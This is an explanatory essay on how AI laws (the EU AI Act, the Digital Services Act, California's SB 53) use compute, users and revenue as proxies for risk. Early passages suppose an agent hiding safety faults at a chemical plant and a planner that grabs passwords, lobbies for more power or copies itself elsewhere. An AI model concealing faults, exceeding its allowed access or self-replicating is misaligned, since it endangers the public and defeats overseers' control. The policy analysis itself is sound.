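The table separates them using four hypothetical systems. "Strong" means the system plans when it runs, regardless of how much selection went into training it.

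| | Narrow use | Wide use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak optimization | A timer overwaters the plants in one greenhouse. | A spam filter hides hospital appointment reminders from a million patients. |
| Strong optimization | An agent that runs one chemical plant conceals safety faults to keep production up. | Copies of that agent run thousands of plants and conceal the same faults. |

The greenhouse timer is clearly the least dangerous and the thousands of plants the most. The other two are harder to rank. If one hidden reminder in 10,000 leads to a death, the spam filter causes 100 deaths. The agent at the single plant might cause more or fewer, depending on what the plant makes and who lives nearby.

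A strong optimizer can do little harm if it has little access to the outside world, since even the best chess program can only choose moves. The argument that strength decides the danger therefore also depends on the claim that a capable planner wouldn't stay within the limits people set for it. A spam filter reaches more people only when somebody installs it, but the agent at the chemical plant might find passwords to other systems, persuade its owners to expand its role, or copy itself to another company's computers.

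## What the law measures: computing power, users or use

Nobody can directly measure how hard a system optimizes or how many of its errors will happen together, so lawmakers have to use criteria that officials can check. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the computing power used to train a model and the job a system does. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a platform's number of users, and California's SB 53 uses computing power and the developer's revenue.

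### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task, if the models pose "systemic risk". *Article 51*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, classifies a model as posing this risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Officials presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

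A common rule of thumb for language models gives a sense of the scale:

training operations ≈ 6 × adjustable numbers × word fragments of training text

Training a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers on 15 trillion word fragments would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion fragments would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

Computing power is also a proxy. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, an explanatory note to the law, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Capability is itself a proxy for danger, and either proxy can be wrong. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Commission can adjust the threshold to account for this, but it was still 10²⁵ operations in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026.

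The count also includes only computing done before deployment, such as training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Picking the best of 60,000 answers after deployment can move a model's output by 10 nats without adding to the total. So the threshold is at best a rough guide to optimization strength, and it doesn't show whether a model plans.

The Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to reach. As quoted in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, the definition requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, rights or society. Read literally,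 the definition requires high-impact capabilities but not reach. Recital 111, however, treats a large impact due to reach as an alternative to capability.

When the Commission decides whether a single model belongs in the class, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the market, which officials presume if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold. User numbers count for less than compute. A model that passes 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in the class, but one with 10,000 business users has met only one criterion, and the Commission still has to decide.

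The AI Act Service Desk advises that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can also determine such a decision.

### Users as a stand-in for influence

Röttger and colleagues argue for giving reach more weight. They are concerned with biases that hardly matter in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions of them, such as a chatbot's tendency to argue against regulating AI. A model doesn't have to be among the most capable to do this. They think such risks are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but almost certainly happening already.

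Röttger and colleagues propose that companies report how many people use each model every month, and that officials treat this number as relevant once it reaches the millions. A model's supplier may not be able to count all of these people. If another company builds an app on the model and 2 million people use the app, the supplier may see only one customer. Röttger and colleagues would therefore have the app's operator report its users too.

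The study counts only people who give a model input and get a response. It leaves out anyone who sees a ranked feed or whose email goes through a spam filter, because including them would mean counting nearly every internet user. This keeps the number meaningful, but it excludes most of the people simple learned rules affect. The study also sets aside models in hospitals, finance and infrastructure, so its claim that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe doesn't cover the places where a shared fault might do the most damage.

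The Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, covers feeds. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The law uses this number as a proxy for influence over public life, regardless of how the software works. Operators of these services must assess the risks that the services, including their recommender systems, pose to society, take steps to reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. They must also offer users a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling them.

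In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcing the AI Act for AI systems built into these very large platforms. Its stated reasons include the platforms' "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms". Officials are to start from the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires.

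Any fixed threshold treats similar cases differently. If harm is proportional to users, a platform with 46 million users does about 5% more harm than one with 44 million, but only the larger one has the extra duties. The DSA also counts each platform separately. Ten platforms with 10 million users each, and no users in common, could rank posts by the same formula and make the same mistake for 100 million people without any platform reaching the threshold.

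### California's single incident

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers of such models have the heaviest duties if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

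Here too, computing power is a proxy for capability. Revenue is used to judge whether a company can afford to comply, since the law is meant to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers responded to opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. The legislature conceded in the law that smaller developers' models might pose catastrophic risks in future. From 2027, a state department will review the definitions every year.

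The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm that adds up over many incidents. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that costs its users $1 million a day in small mistakes would do more than $1 billion in damage within three years without meeting this definition.

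### Three systems, four tests

The differences between these laws are clearest when each law is applied to the same three systems: an engagement-ranked feed on a very large platform, a small medical score that many hospitals use, and a very powerful model that only its developer uses.

| Test | Ranked feed | Medical score | Internal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act: 10²⁵ operations | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the Act covers internal use |
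| AI Act: high-risk use | Missed | Probably caught, but not yet | Missed for most uses |
| DSA: 45 million users | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| SB 53: 10²⁶ operations | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Neither compute threshold applies to the feed, however much computing power went into it, because a network that only predicts reactions to posts isn't a general-purpose model. Ranking posts isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses either. That leaves the DSA, under which the company assesses its own formula first and outside auditors then check its work. But effects on users can be hard to detect, and finding the political effects of X's feed took an experiment with nearly 5,000 people.

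The medical score is far too small for any compute threshold. By the same rule of thumb, training a score with 100 weights on 400,000 patient records in 100 passes would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. The EU threshold is about 400 trillion times higher. Counting users wouldn't help either, because the users are hospital staff, not the 200 million Americans whom health-care prediction tools score each year.

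The AI Act has a separate category for high-risk systems, which depends on use rather than size. It includes AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, so a sepsis alarm would probably qualify. A tool that ranks patients for extra care is a less certain case, though it could qualify if a public authority used it to decide who is eligible for health services. Among other duties, developers of high-risk systems must meet standards for their training data and monitor their products after sale. Either of these two duties could have exposed the faults in the original sepsis model.

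But the July 2026 amendment delayed these rules until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could keep using an old, faulty score, and the new rules would apply to its developer only if the design changed significantly. The developer's duties are also the same whether the score ranks a thousand patients or a hundred million, and nobody has to check whether competing products share its mistake.

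SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must assess the catastrophic risks of using its own frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and normally send the state a summary every three months. This duty depends on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a model with 10²⁷ operations and not have to send these summaries. It would still have to report serious safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a transparency report until it made the model available to others.

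It isn't settled whether EU law applies to such a model. The AI Act covers companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which could include using it in the developer's own offices. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes into use, and systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, concludes that the Act applies to internal use outside these exceptions, and that developing better products doesn't count as purely scientific research.

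Another explanatory note, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives some support to both sides. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to their obligations. Even on the broad reading, the Act wouldn't cover a model that a company runs abroad if neither the model nor its output were used in the EU.

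Together, the four tests cover all three systems, at least as written. They deal much less well with systems that react to one another. Pricing programs at neighboring petrol stations, for example, would each fall below every threshold, although the harm comes from their combined effect.

### Is safety decided at deployment?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. If they are right, a compute threshold measures the wrong stage, and rules about use matter more. Vehicle recalls, trading pauses and limits on agents' permissions all apply during use.

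Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new methods from making products and from people adopting those products. A new method can appear suddenly, but organizations take years to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most of these used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Slow adoption gives people time to find faults and regulators time to act.

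That survey is good evidence that advanced methods spread slowly in high-stakes work, but weaker evidence that the work is safe, because a simple rule can be wrong too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Epic sepsis model as an example of why caution is needed, but that model was already in wide use when researchers in Michigan showed how badly it performed. Slow adoption also stops protecting people once they use a system regularly. ChatGPT was already part of its users' routines when OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025, so the new behavior reached them within days.

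Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI becomes vastly more powerful in a short time, though they don't claim that AI progress will stop. They recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks, and warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

One reply is that some harms can begin before release. An agent that a developer uses to write code or run experiments may have access to valuable systems long before any customer sees it, and Apollo Research considers automated AI research one of the most consequential uses of internal models. The disagreement is partly about what "deployment" means. If it includes a company's use of its own model, then danger still begins when someone puts the model to work, and the mistake is to wait for a public launch before checking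 it. A programming error once made OpenAI train a model to be as sexually explicit as possible, but no users were exposed to it.

The argument about deployment applies less well to theft. Someone who steals an unreleased model can use it without the developer's safeguards, and no rule about deployment would prevent that. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft.

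The other reply is that rules at the point of use work best when people can undo a mistake. Waymo could pause its whole fleet, and OpenAI could restore the previous version of ChatGPT. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't withdraw the copies, so a fault found later remains in every copy that people keep using. Even a successful withdrawal may leave some of the harm in place. When X users went back to a chronological feed, they still followed the accounts the algorithm had led them to. Likewise, a better model the following year doesn't help a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed.
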